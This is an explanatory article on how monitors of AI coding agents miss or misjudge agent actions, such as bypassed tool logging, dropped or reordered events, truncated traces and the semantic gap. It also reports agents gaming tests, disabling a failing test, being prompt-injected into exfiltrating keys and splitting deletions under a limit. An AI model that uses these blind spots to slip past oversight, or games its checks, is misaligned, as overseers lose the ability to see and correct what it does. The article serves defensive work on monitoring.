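# Why separately deployed monitors of AI systems can diverge from what the monitored system actually does

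## What is a separately deployed monitor, and what does it mean for it to diverge?

A separately deployed monitor uses records of an AI system's activity to judge whether that activity breaks a rule. The monitored system, including its model, prompts, tools and memory, is called the *primary system*. "Separately deployed" means that the monitor is built, run and updated apart from the primary system, often by a different team and on a different schedule.

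Computer scientists were using runtime verification, which checks running programs against written requirements, long before language models existed. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) presents it as especially useful for systems that an observer can see only in part. AI developers later applied the same idea to agents, which are language models that call tools and work through long tasks faster than people can read along. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines *monitorability* as how far an overseer can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to work out what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

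A monitor diverges when its account of the primary system differs from what that system did. This matters because the people in charge usually have only the monitor's account to rely on.

### One action, from decision to verdict

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with one tool for reading, writing and running files, one for querying the company's database, and one for fetching web pages. The agent is not allowed to delete customer records without an engineer's approval. Another team maintains a second language model that reads the transcript of each finished task and reports violations.

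An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test accounts. The agent lists every account with no login since January 2025, gets 412 results, and treats them all as test accounts, but 37 of them belong to paying customers. The agent's model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the database tool and contains a delete query. The tool sends the query to the database, which deletes all 412 accounts.

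Their disappearance is the *effect*, a change that the primary system makes in the world. The *instrumentation*, the code that produces records and passes them to the monitor, writes an *event*. An event is one record of the agent's activity, in this case the time, the tool's name, the query and the database's reply. The ordered list of events from the whole task is the *trace*. The monitoring model reads the trace and returns a *verdict* of violation, no violation or unknown.

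In Bollig's treatment, a monitor may confirm that a system kept a rule only if every run compatible with the observations keeps it, and may report a breach only if every such run breaks it. Otherwise, "unknown" is the correct answer, not a malfunction. If the agent had deleted the accounts without listing them first, the trace would not have shown whose accounts they were, and a careful monitor could not have determined whether the agent kept the rule.

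The record can differ from what happened at almost every step of this chain. The transcript opens with the agent's description of its plan, which mentions only test accounts. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a paper on runtime verification for agents, points out that a model's claim that an action was approved is no evidence of approval. The tool call is only an attempt. The database might refuse it, or might carry it out and then drop the connection, leaving an event that records an error even though the accounts are gone. It might also delete more than the query mentions, if its settings remove a customer's orders along with the account. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects for this sort of reason, since a rejected request belongs in the audit history but changed nothing.

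A monitor can misread the events it receives, but it can also diverge because of how those events are recorded and delivered. Instrumentation on the database tool records only what passes through that tool. In Ferrando's design, a trace lists events in the order they were delivered, which may not match their timestamps, so an approval that arrives late could appear after the deletion it permitted. Filtering can also make an old approval look recent if a rule requires an approval within the last six observations and someone has removed routine diagnostic events to save space.

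### Kinds of monitor

The company's monitor is a language model that reads transcripts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that this arrangement is now common. The monitoring model reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. In a 2025 experiment described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a separate model looked for signs that a coding agent was gaming its tests. It caught substantially more gaming when it read the agent's reasoning than when it saw the actions alone, and a weaker model could monitor a stronger one. This single experiment doesn't show how far the result extends to other pairs of models.

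A simpler alternative is to check events against fixed rules. A rule might require an approval event before any deletion event, and it always returns the same answer on the same trace. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) prefers this consistency, and argues that a language model acting as judge hallucinates and adds its own randomness to the agent's. Its monitor converts a coding agent's run into a graph of actions and searches the graph for known patterns of drift. But someone has to fit such rules to the agent's tools. *Cadence* (2026), another paper on supervising coding agents, notes that a rule-based system called LivePlan needs manual adjustment for each new agent, and that rules miss reasoning errors that can only be noticed by reading natural language.

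Classifiers score each event or transcript and flag those that score above a cut-off. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a classifier called Jev over 220,297 real tool calls. With a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it flagged 3,814 of them (1.73%) as dangerous. Another 3,014 calls scored between 0.45 and 0.5, so lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would have raised the number of flags by almost 80% with no change in what the agents did. Olickel calls the classifier useful but would not trust it to secure an agent.

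Statistical monitors track totals and averages over many runs, such as the number of database rows deleted per day, and raise an alert when a figure leaves its usual range. They take little compute and don't require understanding any single task. But the loss of 37 customer accounts could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary day's total.

Probes read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, so they do not depend on what the model writes. They require access to those internals, which developers have but companies that rent a model from them normally lack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run on every token (roughly, every word fragment) a model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company said its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much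 computing power as the models it monitors.

By October the system had four layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, as a check on what the probes miss. The automated investigation compares the agent's conversation records with network logs and system telemetry, so it is the only one of the methods above that tests the records themselves.

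### Judging afterwards and blocking

A monitor that reads finished transcripts can report that the 412 accounts were deleted, but it cannot prevent the deletion. Nor can a monitor that works alongside a running agent without holding it up, such as Wink, a language-model monitor that *Cadence* describes as inspecting the agent's trajectory while the agent continues to run. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something concerning. That may be quick enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but not to stop a delete query, which takes less than a second.

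Other monitors hold an action until they have judged it. Inc. Russia reported that Watcher, a product of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sits between a coding agent and its next action and can block the action or ask a person to confirm it. Ferrando describes this difference in terms of instrumentation. An *observation event* reports activity and lets it proceed, while a *decision event* comes before the operation and holds it until the monitors respond. An event marked "before" is not necessarily a decision event, since instrumentation that only observes can also send one.

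Writers disagree about whether a system that blocks actions is still a monitor. Taylor and colleagues describe using monitors to block harmful actions as a core approach to AI safety. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, a paper about controlling what AI systems do in the world, argues that a monitor that gains the power to block is no longer a monitor but a "governance boundary". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate items. The choice of term matters little for divergence, because a separately built and updated blocking monitor still judges a description of an action, may judge it wrongly, and cannot stop an action that bypasses it.

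### Record divergence and verdict divergence

*Record divergence* occurs when the trace differs from what the primary system did. Suppose the agent deletes the accounts without using the database tool. It writes a script that opens its own connection to the database, and runs the script with the file tool. The database tool's instrumentation produces nothing, so the trace contains one event for the new file and one for running it, but no deletion. Even if the monitor judged this trace faultlessly, the company would still be wrong about what the agent did. The opposite can also happen, e.g., when the trace shows a deletion that the database later reversed.

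"Trace" in this definition means the list of events as the monitor receives it. If a filter discards the deletion event on the way, that is also record divergence, even if a complete copy is stored elsewhere.

*Verdict divergence* occurs when the trace is accurate but the monitor judges it wrongly. In the original run, where the agent used the database tool, the trace contains everything the monitoring model needs to judge correctly. It includes the full delete query and, in an earlier event, the list of accounts, which shows 37 paid subscriptions. But the model reads the engineer's request to clean up test accounts and the agent's cheerful summary, and returns "no violation". A false alarm would also count as verdict divergence, although most of the worry about monitors is about misses.

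The distinction matters in practice because a more capable monitoring model might well have caught the subscriptions, but would have done little to help the company with the script.

A monitor can sometimes infer an event that it never received. Bollig compares several systems in which an error is itself invisible to the observer. In one, the system's visible behaviour changes after the error, so the observer can eventually work out that the error happened. In another, the visible behaviour never changes, so no observer can tell a faulty run from a sound one. The company's trace will contain evidence of the missed event if a later query through the database tool returns a count of accounts that has dropped by 412, but not if nothing touches the accounts table again.

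Three quantities describe how much divergence occurs. The *violation rate*, v, is the share of the system's actions that break the rule. *Coverage*, c, is the share of the system's actions that reach the monitor. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of violations reaching the monitor that it flags. Low coverage reflects record divergence, and a low detection rate reflects verdict divergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, with v = 0.01, c = 0.95 and d = 0.8. There are 100 violations. If they are spread evenly over all the agent's actions, 95 reach the monitor, which flags 76 and misses 19. The other five never reach it. In general, the monitor flags a share c × d of all violations, here 76%, and fails to flag N × v × (1 − c × d) violations among N actions.

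Violations may not be evenly spread across actions. If the missing 5% of actions are the ones that the agent's own scripts carry out, and half of all violations happen in those scripts, then only 50 violations reach the monitor and it flags 40, even though coverage is still 95%.

Developers and evaluators already treat the two measures as separate problems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims that outside evaluators should test inside an AI company, including that monitors run in every internal deployment context and that they would detect a rogue deployment. The coverage claim counts contexts rather than actions, so it can be true even if a monitor receives only some of what happens in a context. Even this coarser standard is demanding. Until its changes in the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments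 and on training runs of its most advanced models, and did not monitor every run that used tools.

### Three causes

McCann gives three reasons a log can differ from the execution it describes: the logging system misses events, its model of the primary system is incomplete, or the primary system changes while that model stays fixed. "Model" here means the monitor's built-in assumptions about what the primary system can do and what its records signify, not a neural network. McCann states these causes in a single sentence, after making the much stronger claim that separation makes divergence inevitable, and supports them only by remarking that every operations team has seen logs that contradict what a system did. Still, as a list of things to look for, it fits the company's case well.

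The script that opened its own connection is an example of a missed event. An incomplete model would explain the misjudged trace if the monitor's instructions never mentioned that a long-inactive account can still belong to a paying customer. In that case, the monitor had the relevant facts but lacked the information needed to interpret them.

A change to the monitored system can cause either kind of divergence. Suppose the company gives the agent a new tool called "archive", which moves accounts to cheap storage and erases them after 30 days. If nobody adds instrumentation to the tool, its calls never reach the monitor and c falls. If the calls do reach the monitor, d falls instead, because the monitor's instructions cover only the old tools and archiving sounds harmless. In both cases the monitor itself is unchanged, but the company's earlier measurements of c and d no longer apply to the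 system it runs.

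## How do events go missing before the monitor sees them?

Coverage can fall short of 100% even when nobody has changed the agent and it isn't hiding anything. Most of the causes are ordinary engineering choices and faults. Some leave a *marked gap*, where the trace shows that something is missing, e.g., through a placeholder or a jump in the event numbers. Others leave a *silent gap*, where the trace looks as if the missing events never happened.

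### Actions that nothing records

The agent's script bypassed the database tool, so it left no deletion event. In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare lists several other ways a recorder can miss events, drawn from work on AgentTrace, a recorder for coding agents. The recorder may start after the session has begun, a child process may run outside the recorder's coverage, or a network request may bypass the proxy that logs them. If the company's recorder started a few seconds late, the monitor might receive the delete query without the list of accounts that preceded it.

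Scripts are an especially large gap in a log of tool calls, which records only that the agent ran one. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a skill, a folder of guidance and helper scripts that an agent loads for a task. An attacker adds one instruction to the skill telling the agent to run a certain script before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the check the task called for. The agent's log contains a single tool call that finished successfully, while the operating system's record shows a program opening a private key file and then connecting to the outside server.

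Agents also delegate work to subagents, which are separate model sessions that report back to the one that started them. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a paper on agents that speed up low-level code, draws on nine archived sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The subagents in those sessions have their own transcripts, and the paper counts their tool calls separately from the parent's. If the company's agent hands the clean-up to a subagent and the monitor receives only the parent's transcript, the delete query will be in a transcript the monitor never receives.

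An agent can also cause actions that happen after its session ends. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) staged such a case in *AgentLoupe*, in which an agent adds an entry to the computer's schedule of recurring jobs. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. By then the agent has exited, and the script is not a descendant of any process the agent started. Recorders built into the agent's software capture the new schedule entry but not the later run. The company could have the same problem without an attacker. If an agent schedules a nightly clean-up that deletes accounts, its trace records one file edit but none of the later deletions, which can continue for weeks after the monitor has cleared the trace.

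Even when a tool logs an event, the record can fail to reach the monitor. *Runtime Verification Under Access Restrictions*, by Taleb, Khoury and Hallé, notes that developers often insert logging statements by hand and assign their severity levels unreliably. If the database tool's developer classed deletions as routine and the company forwards only warnings, the monitor receives no record of the deletions.

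### Events that disappear on the way

Recording takes time and storage, so many systems record less than they could. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) describes a method that switches monitoring on and off to keep its overhead within a set limit. Taleb and colleagues cite earlier work on a media player whose instrumentation may produce only a fixed number of events in each time interval. It replaces any further event with a placeholder, which marks the gap. If a company instead stores every tenth event and discards the rest without placeholders, it leaves no record that events are missing.

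Some recorders take snapshots at intervals instead of recording each event, and they miss whatever starts and ends between two snapshots. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, measured this by launching short-lived processes at random moments, 30 times for each setting. Processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds appeared in 18 of 30 runs when the recorder took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it took one every 500 milliseconds. Processes that lasted about 263 milliseconds appeared in only 13 of 30 runs at the 500-millisecond interval. Frequent snapshots slow down the work being monitored, though. The recorder lengthened the three workloads that Wong and Chen timed by a median of 62% to 409%.

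Log reduction removes events that look redundant. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) includes an algorithm that drops an entry if the same process made the same call with the same arguments within a set time window. This is sensible when a program opens one file hundreds of times. But suppose the company's agent must back up the database before each deletion. If a long-running process issues the same backup command twice within the window, the log will omit the second backup.

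Events can also be lost unintentionally when a buffer fills. Instrumentation usually writes events to a fixed block of memory, and another program reads them from there. If events arrive faster than that program can read them, some are lost. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists event loss at high event rates as a known problem of operating-system auditing. *AgentSight* (2025), an early system-level monitor for agents, reduces the load by discarding events in the kernel unless they come from the agent's processes. This makes the buffer less likely to fill, but it also excludes events from the scheduled script in the *AgentLoupe* case.

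Events lost to a full buffer are unlikely to be spread evenly across a run. An agent produces few events while reading documentation, but a burst of them when it deletes 412 accounts one at a time. The buffer is most likely to overflow during the busiest minutes, which in this example are the ones the company most needs to see.

A crash can prevent a system from recording the result of an action that has already taken effect. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent's software records that it has dispatched a request to create a support ticket. The ticket service creates the ticket, but the agent's software crashes before storing the result. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may show an unanswered request or omit the call altogether. An event stream with separate entries for dispatching a call and storing its result handles this better, because a dispatch entry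 without a result entry shows where the record is incomplete.

### Events that arrive late or incomplete

A monitor can't use an event that arrives after its verdict, so for that verdict the event is missing. Late events also obscure the order in which things happened, which the monitor needs to know to check a rule such as one requiring backups before deletions. *AgentLoupe* sends the contents of model conversations through one buffer and process activity through another, so it has to restore the sequence afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that once work crosses from one process to another, the order of two neighbouring entries in a transcript is weak evidence of which event came first.

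Monitors that are language models can also miss events because a model can read only so much text at once. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that operate a chemistry simulator whose reports are up to 846,800 characters long. The software around such an agent must either shorten the report or save it to a file for the agent to search, and the same applies to a monitor reading the same run. In the company's case, the evidence of the 37 paying customers is somewhere in a list of 412 accounts. If the pipeline keeps only the first 300 characters of each tool result, the monitor may see only a few genuine test accounts.

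A 300-character limit on recorded text is realistic. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, kept at most that much of each file the agents read. It kept no results from other tools and did not record whether those tools ran or the software refused them. It found that none of the 928 calls to the file-reading tool named a file outside the permitted set, and it states that this finding covers file reads only.

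Shortening a log does less harm when the reader can ask for the missing parts. *LogDx-CI* (2026) compared eleven ways of preparing software build logs for a language model that had to diagnose a failure. When the model read the prepared log once, scores ranged from 0.249 to 0.670 depending on the method. When it could use tools to fetch more of the log, they ranged from 0.690 to 0.749. Diagnosing a failed build is easier than spotting misconduct in one respect, because the model knows that something went wrong and has a reason to keep looking. A monitor reading an apparently successful run may never ask for the missing parts.

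### How much do agents' traces leave out?

In 2026 several groups compared agents' own records with those of the operating system. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks with three models, three times each, using OpenAI's Codex as the surrounding software. They recorded system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) and network traffic from outside the agent. In one run the agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. Its log has 15 steps, but the operating system's record of the same run contains 109 program starts, 30 file accesses and at least 261 network connections. One step, a few lines of code that looked up seven titles, made 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of academic publications.

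These numbers don't mean that coverage is 15 out of 400, because a monitor can infer some effects from the log. The code for the Crossref step appears there, so a monitor could work out that the agent was about to look up titles, though not how many connections that would take. The script that uploads the login keys is different because nothing in its name indicates the upload. A useful measure of coverage would count the effects that a reader cannot recover from the trace, which is harder than counting system calls. The study also found that, among tasks where all three runs passed every test, the agents did something unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the grading files in 7%. Those figures measure what tests of the final result miss rather than what the logs miss, since some of that behaviour may be visible in the agents' logs.

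Other comparisons used staged cases. Cui and colleagues had one process write a file that another later used, then rebuilt from kernel records a chain of events missing from the application's trace. For the scheduled script, Bao and colleagues collected 165 log entries over five exchanges with the model and traced the later connection back to the exchange that caused it. They have not measured how often their method links the wrong events or misses a link. *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (2026) switched off application tracing in two demonstration web services, and system-level instrumentation still supported all 21 groups of operations tested. Ordinary web services follow much more regular paths than agents do, so I don't expect that result to carry over to agents unchanged.

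The operating system's record is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Wong and Chen point out that it covers only the local machine, so it shows a connection to a remote service but not what the service then does. If the company's database runs elsewhere, the record would show that the agent's script had contacted it, but probably not that the script had deleted anything. Gaps in the record can also cause false matches. When Wong and Chen removed the process that had carried out a command and left one similar process in the record, their matching program could attribute the command to the wrong process. When two similar processes remained, the program correctly made no match.

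### One missing event and the wrong verdict

Suppose the company adopts a new rule that the agent must make a backup before each deletion and after any previous deletion. A monitor can check this by remembering only whether the agent has made a backup since the last deletion. It sets this value to yes when it sees a backup and to no when it sees a deletion. If the value was already no when a deletion occurs, the agent has broken the rule.

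| What the agent did | Missing event | Events received | Verdict if the gap is silent | Verdict if the gap is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backup, delete, backup, delete | second backup | backup, delete, delete | violation (false alarm) | unknown |
| backup, delete, delete | last deletion | backup, delete | no violation (miss) | unknown |

The monitor applies the rule correctly in both runs. In the first run, it receives the same list of events that an accurate trace of the second run would contain, so no monitor could tell the two runs apart from that list alone.

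When a gap is marked, the monitor can report that it doesn't know whether the agent kept the rule. In the first run, the monitor receives backup, delete, gap, delete. The agent kept the rule if the gap contains a backup, and broke it if the gap contains, say, a file read. In the second run, the gap at the end may contain a deletion or something harmless.

Reordering can cause the same error even when no events are missing. If the agent performs backup, delete, delete, backup, but the last two events reach the monitor in reverse order, the monitor clears a run that broke the rule.

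With some rules, lost events can cause only one kind of error. If the company banned deletions outright, lost events could hide a violation but couldn't cause a false alarm, because one recorded deletion would prove a violation no matter what else was missing. Lost events cause false alarms when a rule requires something to happen first, such as a backup or an approval, and the record of that step is missing.

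### Monitors built for incomplete traces

Researchers in runtime verification have worked on this problem since at least 2011. Part of the difficulty is that monitors in the standard theory treat a fact's absence from the trace as proof that the fact is false, as Ferrando and Malvone (2024) explain in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. Such a monitor would conclude from the backup's absence from the trace that the agent made no backup. They propose replacing each fact with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", so that a trace can contain neither when the truth is unknown.

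The standard three-valued verdict does not account for missing events by itself, because it assumes that the trace recorded so far is complete. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of that trace satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" (unknown) otherwise. Bollig's version considers every run compatible with the observations, so it can cover missing events too. Which runs are compatible depends on what the monitor's designer believes can go missing. A designer who allowed for silent loss anywhere would get "unknown" for every run under the backup rule, because any trace that appears to satisfy the rule could be missing a deletion, and any trace that appears to violate it could be missing a backup.

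A monitor can rule out more possibilities if it knows more about the gap. Taleb and colleagues note that if events are numbered consecutively, a jump in the numbers reveals how many are missing, though not what they were. Suppose the monitor receives a backup, misses one event, then receives another backup and a deletion. Even if the missing event was a deletion, the first backup covers it, so the agent kept the rule either way. If two events are missing, they may be two deletions in a row, and the verdict is "unknown" again. Joshi and colleagues, whose work Taleb and colleagues summarise, developed an algorithm that determines whether a given rule has a monitor that stays correct despite temporary losses, and builds the monitor if it exists. The algorithm assumes that events disappear completely, and does not deal with events that arrive damaged or vague.

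Taleb and colleagues handle those as well, by modeling a filter between the system and the monitor that can turn each event into a set of possible events. The monitor then checks the rule against every combination and reports what fraction leads to each verdict. In the trace backup, delete, gap, delete, suppose exactly one event is missing, and it was a backup, a deletion or some other call. Only one of the three, the backup, keeps the rule, so the monitor would report two-thirds for "violation". This fraction is a count of possibilities and doesn't measure how often agents do each thing.

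Bartocci and Grosu estimate the probability that a system has broken a rule when the monitor has missed some events. They first learn a hidden Markov model of the system from complete traces. The model has a set of internal states, with probabilities for moving between them and for producing each event. While monitoring is on, the method uses the recorded events to update its estimate of the current state. During a gap, it updates the estimate using only the transition probabilities, averaging over how many events the gap may contain.

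A simplified calculation shows what this adds. Assume that after a deletion, the company's agent makes a backup 90% of the time, makes some other call 9% of the time and deletes again 1% of the time. Assume also that the chance of a deletion coming next is 80% after a backup, 5% after another call and 1% after a deletion. For the trace backup, delete, one missing event, delete, the three explanations have these weights:

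- backup: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
- other call: 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045
- deletion: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The last two break the rule. Together they make up 0.0046 of a total of 0.7246, so the probability of a violation is about 0.6%, compared with the two-thirds that came from counting possibilities.

That number is useful for deciding which gaps to investigate, but it assumes the agent behaved inside the gap as it did in the complete traces. This is reasonable if a timer switches monitoring off, but not if the gap exists because the agent ran an unusual script or because an unusual burst of activity filled the buffer. The calculation can also take more computation than it saves. In Bartocci and Grosu's measurements, the original algorithm often took over ten times as much effort as monitoring the events would have. Calculating the answers in advance makes it fast, but requires memory and a known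 distribution of lengths for each gap. A third version tracks a sample of possible states, and larger samples improve accuracy but require more computation. It also helps to quickly check part of the program's state when a gap ends, which for the company might be the time of the latest backup.

*A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) extends the probabilistic approach to systems that a finite set of states cannot describe. Its example is a Mars rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. If none arrives, the rover can infer that one went missing, and that it was probably a routine signal, because those make up 90% of messages in the rover's normal state. The rover can detect the gap because it knows when messages are due. A coding agent has no such timetable, so an hour without a recorded deletion may only mean that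 the agent deleted nothing.

Other methods report what the log leaves undecided instead of guessing. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a method that checks as much of a privacy policy as the log allows, reduces the policy to the part still undecided, and repeats this as the log grows. For the company, the remaining part might be "was there a backup between 14:02 and 14:07?", which an engineer can answer. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong compliance from conditional compliance, in which a run counts as compliant if certain unrecorded steps took place.

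Most of this work requires knowing where the gaps are, or at least which steps the record should contain. Agents' traces often lack that information. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes measuring what fraction of a run's phases the record covers, but acknowledges that this measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never occurred from an unrecorded one. It suggests explicitly marking the start and end of each phase. These markers would help detect a crash halfway through a backup, but not a script that deletes accounts over its own connection.

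A second log can expose some silent gaps. Taleb and colleagues describe an approach by Basin and colleagues in which a log marks each event at each moment as "happened", "did not happen" or "?". Its policy language also handles logs that disagree. Suppose the agent's trace shows one backup and the storage system's log shows two. The company can write its policy to accept the storage system's record, which removes the false alarm, or to treat the second backup as "?", which makes the monitor return "unknown" and means someone has to investigate.

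## How can a monitor that receives every event still be wrong?

Even if the company repairs its instrumentation so that every event reaches the monitor on time and in the right order, the monitor can still misjudge a run. An event records only some of the facts about an action, and whether the agent broke a rule may depend on facts the event leaves out.

### Different runs with the same trace

The company's database tool reads the address of the database from a configuration setting, which the instrumentation does not record. Two engineers give the agent the same clean-up task, but the setting points to a fresh test copy of the live database on the first engineer's machine and to the live database on the second's. In both runs, the agent sends the same delete query and gets a reply showing 412 deleted rows. The two traces are identical apart from the timestamps, but only the second run deletes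 the live records of 37 paying customers.

Let *obs* be the function that turns an execution, meaning everything that happened in a run, into the trace that the monitor receives. Given a trace *t*, the monitor can narrow the possibilities down to the set

C(t) = {e : obs(e) = t}

and no further. A definite verdict requires every execution in C(t) to agree, and here C(t) contains both engineers' runs, so the only justified verdict is "unknown". Bollig models each step of an execution as a set of facts, and *obs* keeps the facts on a fixed list and drops the rest. If "connected to the live database" is not on the list, it vanishes from every step, although no step is missing. Ferrando and Malvone use a relation that groups together facts the monitor can't tell apart. A deletion from the test database and a deletion from the live one would belong to the same group.

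A monitor often has to either flag a run or pass it. If 98 of every 100 such deletions go to the test database, a monitor that always passes them is right 98% of the time but misses both violations. A monitor that flags them all catches both violations but raises 98 false alarms. One that flags half of them at random flags, on average, half of the violations and half of the harmless deletions. For runs with identical traces, a monitor's expected detection rate always equals its expected false-alarm rate.

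This is verdict divergence, since the trace is accurate. In the earlier case, the monitoring model overlooked the paid subscriptions, which a more capable model might have noticed. Here, no model can recover the database's address from the traces, but one extra field in the event would provide it.

A later event may show which of the two runs happened, such as the agent reading a complaint from a customer who can't log in. But if such a sign can take any amount of time to appear, as in one of Bollig's examples, its absence from the record never proves that no error has happened so far.

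### Assumptions about the system

Engineers usually know something about a system that its trace doesn't contain, and a monitor can use that knowledge. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, represent an assumption as a set A of executions that the system might produce. The monitor then considers only executions in both C(t) and A. If the company declares that the agent's tool always connects to the test database, the monitor excludes the second engineer's run and changes its verdict from "unknown" to "no violation".

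Good assumptions can help a monitor reach the right verdict when some readings are unknown. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) replaced some readings from a car's test drive with unknown values, then used a monitor to check whether the drive met the requirements for a valid emissions test. Without assumptions, the monitor reached no certain verdict. When they added the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little between readings, it gave the right answer with up to 4% of the inputs unknown.

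A false assumption can make the monitor certain and wrong. In another of their examples, a monitor checks that one user, A, accounts for at most half of a computer's total processor load. It has seven readings, three of them unknown. The four known readings add up to 24, of which 1 belongs to A. Call the unknown reading from the other users *n*, and the sum of A's two unknown readings *m*. The rule is then

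1 + m ≤ (24 + n + m) / 2, which simplifies to m ≤ 22 + n.

Kallwies and colleagues assume that every reading lies between 0 and 10. That makes *m* at most 20, so the rule holds whatever the unknown values are, and the monitor confirms it.

If the assumption is false, A's two unknown readings could be 15 each, with *n* equal to 0. A would then have used 31 of 54 units, which is more than half, but the monitor would give the same verdict as before because its inputs are the same. Kallwies and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm is sound, meaning that its conclusions follow from the rule, the readings and the assumptions taken together. The proof still holds in this case because it does not cover whether the assumptions are true.

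Cimatti and colleagues provide a partial safeguard, a fourth verdict called "out-of-model" that their monitor gives when no execution in A fits the observations. In the load example, a visible reading of 12 would trigger this verdict, but the known readings of 10, 4, 1 and 9 all fit. The second engineer's trace also fits the company's assumption about the test database. The safeguard works only when breaking the assumption leaves something in the trace that the assumption rules out.

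Language-model monitors rely on assumptions too, but these come from training and a page or two of instructions, so nobody can list them all. If the instructions describe the database tool as "used for test data", the monitor may assume this is always true, and nothing requires it to report a run that contradicts the description.

### The semantic gap

Recording more facts makes C(t) smaller, but a recorder's position limits which facts it can capture. Security researchers ran into this limit well before anyone built AI agents. In virtual machine introspection, a security tool monitors a computer from outside its operating system, typically from the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. Malware that takes over the operating system then can't simply switch the tool off.

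The tool's protected position makes the data it receives harder to interpret. In *SoK*, a survey of the method, Jain, Baig and colleagues explain that security rules usually concern files and processes, while the hypervisor has direct access only to memory contents and hardware operations. They call this mismatch the *semantic gap*. Even to list the running programs, the tool has to find the right regions of memory and decode the raw bytes into command lines and user IDs. One running Linux kernel they cite contained 29,488 core data structures of 231 types. Malware can exploit decoding mistakes, for instance by running inside a harmless program's process so that the list looks normal. Jain and colleagues found that all the existing solutions implicitly assumed a benign operating system, which often contradicted the reason for watching it from outside.

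*AgentSight* applied the term to AI agents in 2025. In its example, an agent tidying up code reads a web page containing hidden instructions and inserts a backdoor. The application's log shows a successful "execute script" call, and the operating system's record shows a shell writing to a file. Both are accurate, but neither reveals the backdoor. In the company's case, the tool's log contains the query but not the database's address. The operating system's record contains the address of the machine the tool connected to, but probably not the query, which would normally be encrypted in transit. Each record distinguishes runs that look identical in the other, so an investigator with both could tell the two engineers' runs apart.

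*AgentSight* joins the two kinds of record by tracing which process started which, looking for system activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matching file names and commands that occur in both. A second language model then judges the combined trace. In one staged attack, hidden instructions made an agent send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. *AgentSight* merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. A single test doesn't establish a detection rate, and the score still depends on a language model's judgement.

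Even a complete record of an agent's effects may not show its purpose. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, give the example of an agent whose task is to make a failing test suite pass. It comments out line 22 of a test file and runs the tests. The command and the changed file are the same whether the agent is looking for the cause of the failure or disabling a check that its code can't satisfy.

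The gap also affects what counts as permission. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that tool descriptions are in natural language and don't declare side effects, so an agent might read "clean up old records" as authority for a bulk deletion. It proposes that the platform classify calls as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and require extra authorisation for the irreversible ones. This is attractive because it mostly avoids the question of purpose. An irreversible deletion needs approval whether or not the agent misunderstood its instructions. But somebody still has to classify each call correctly, and a delete query that is easy to undo on a test copy may be impossible to undo on the live database.

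### Harmless steps, harmful runs

A monitor can also have all the facts it needs but consider too few of them together. Suppose the company allows the agent to delete up to 50 accounts per task without approval. If the agent deletes the 412 accounts in nine batches, eight of 50 and one of 12, no single call exceeds 50, so a monitor that judges each call separately will pass all nine.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the general case as a trace in which every action is safe given its immediate context, but the trace as a whole violates a safety rule. Reading an internal document and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may leak them. A rule-based monitor can handle this combination by tracking whether the agent has read any credentials, but someone has to think of the combination first.

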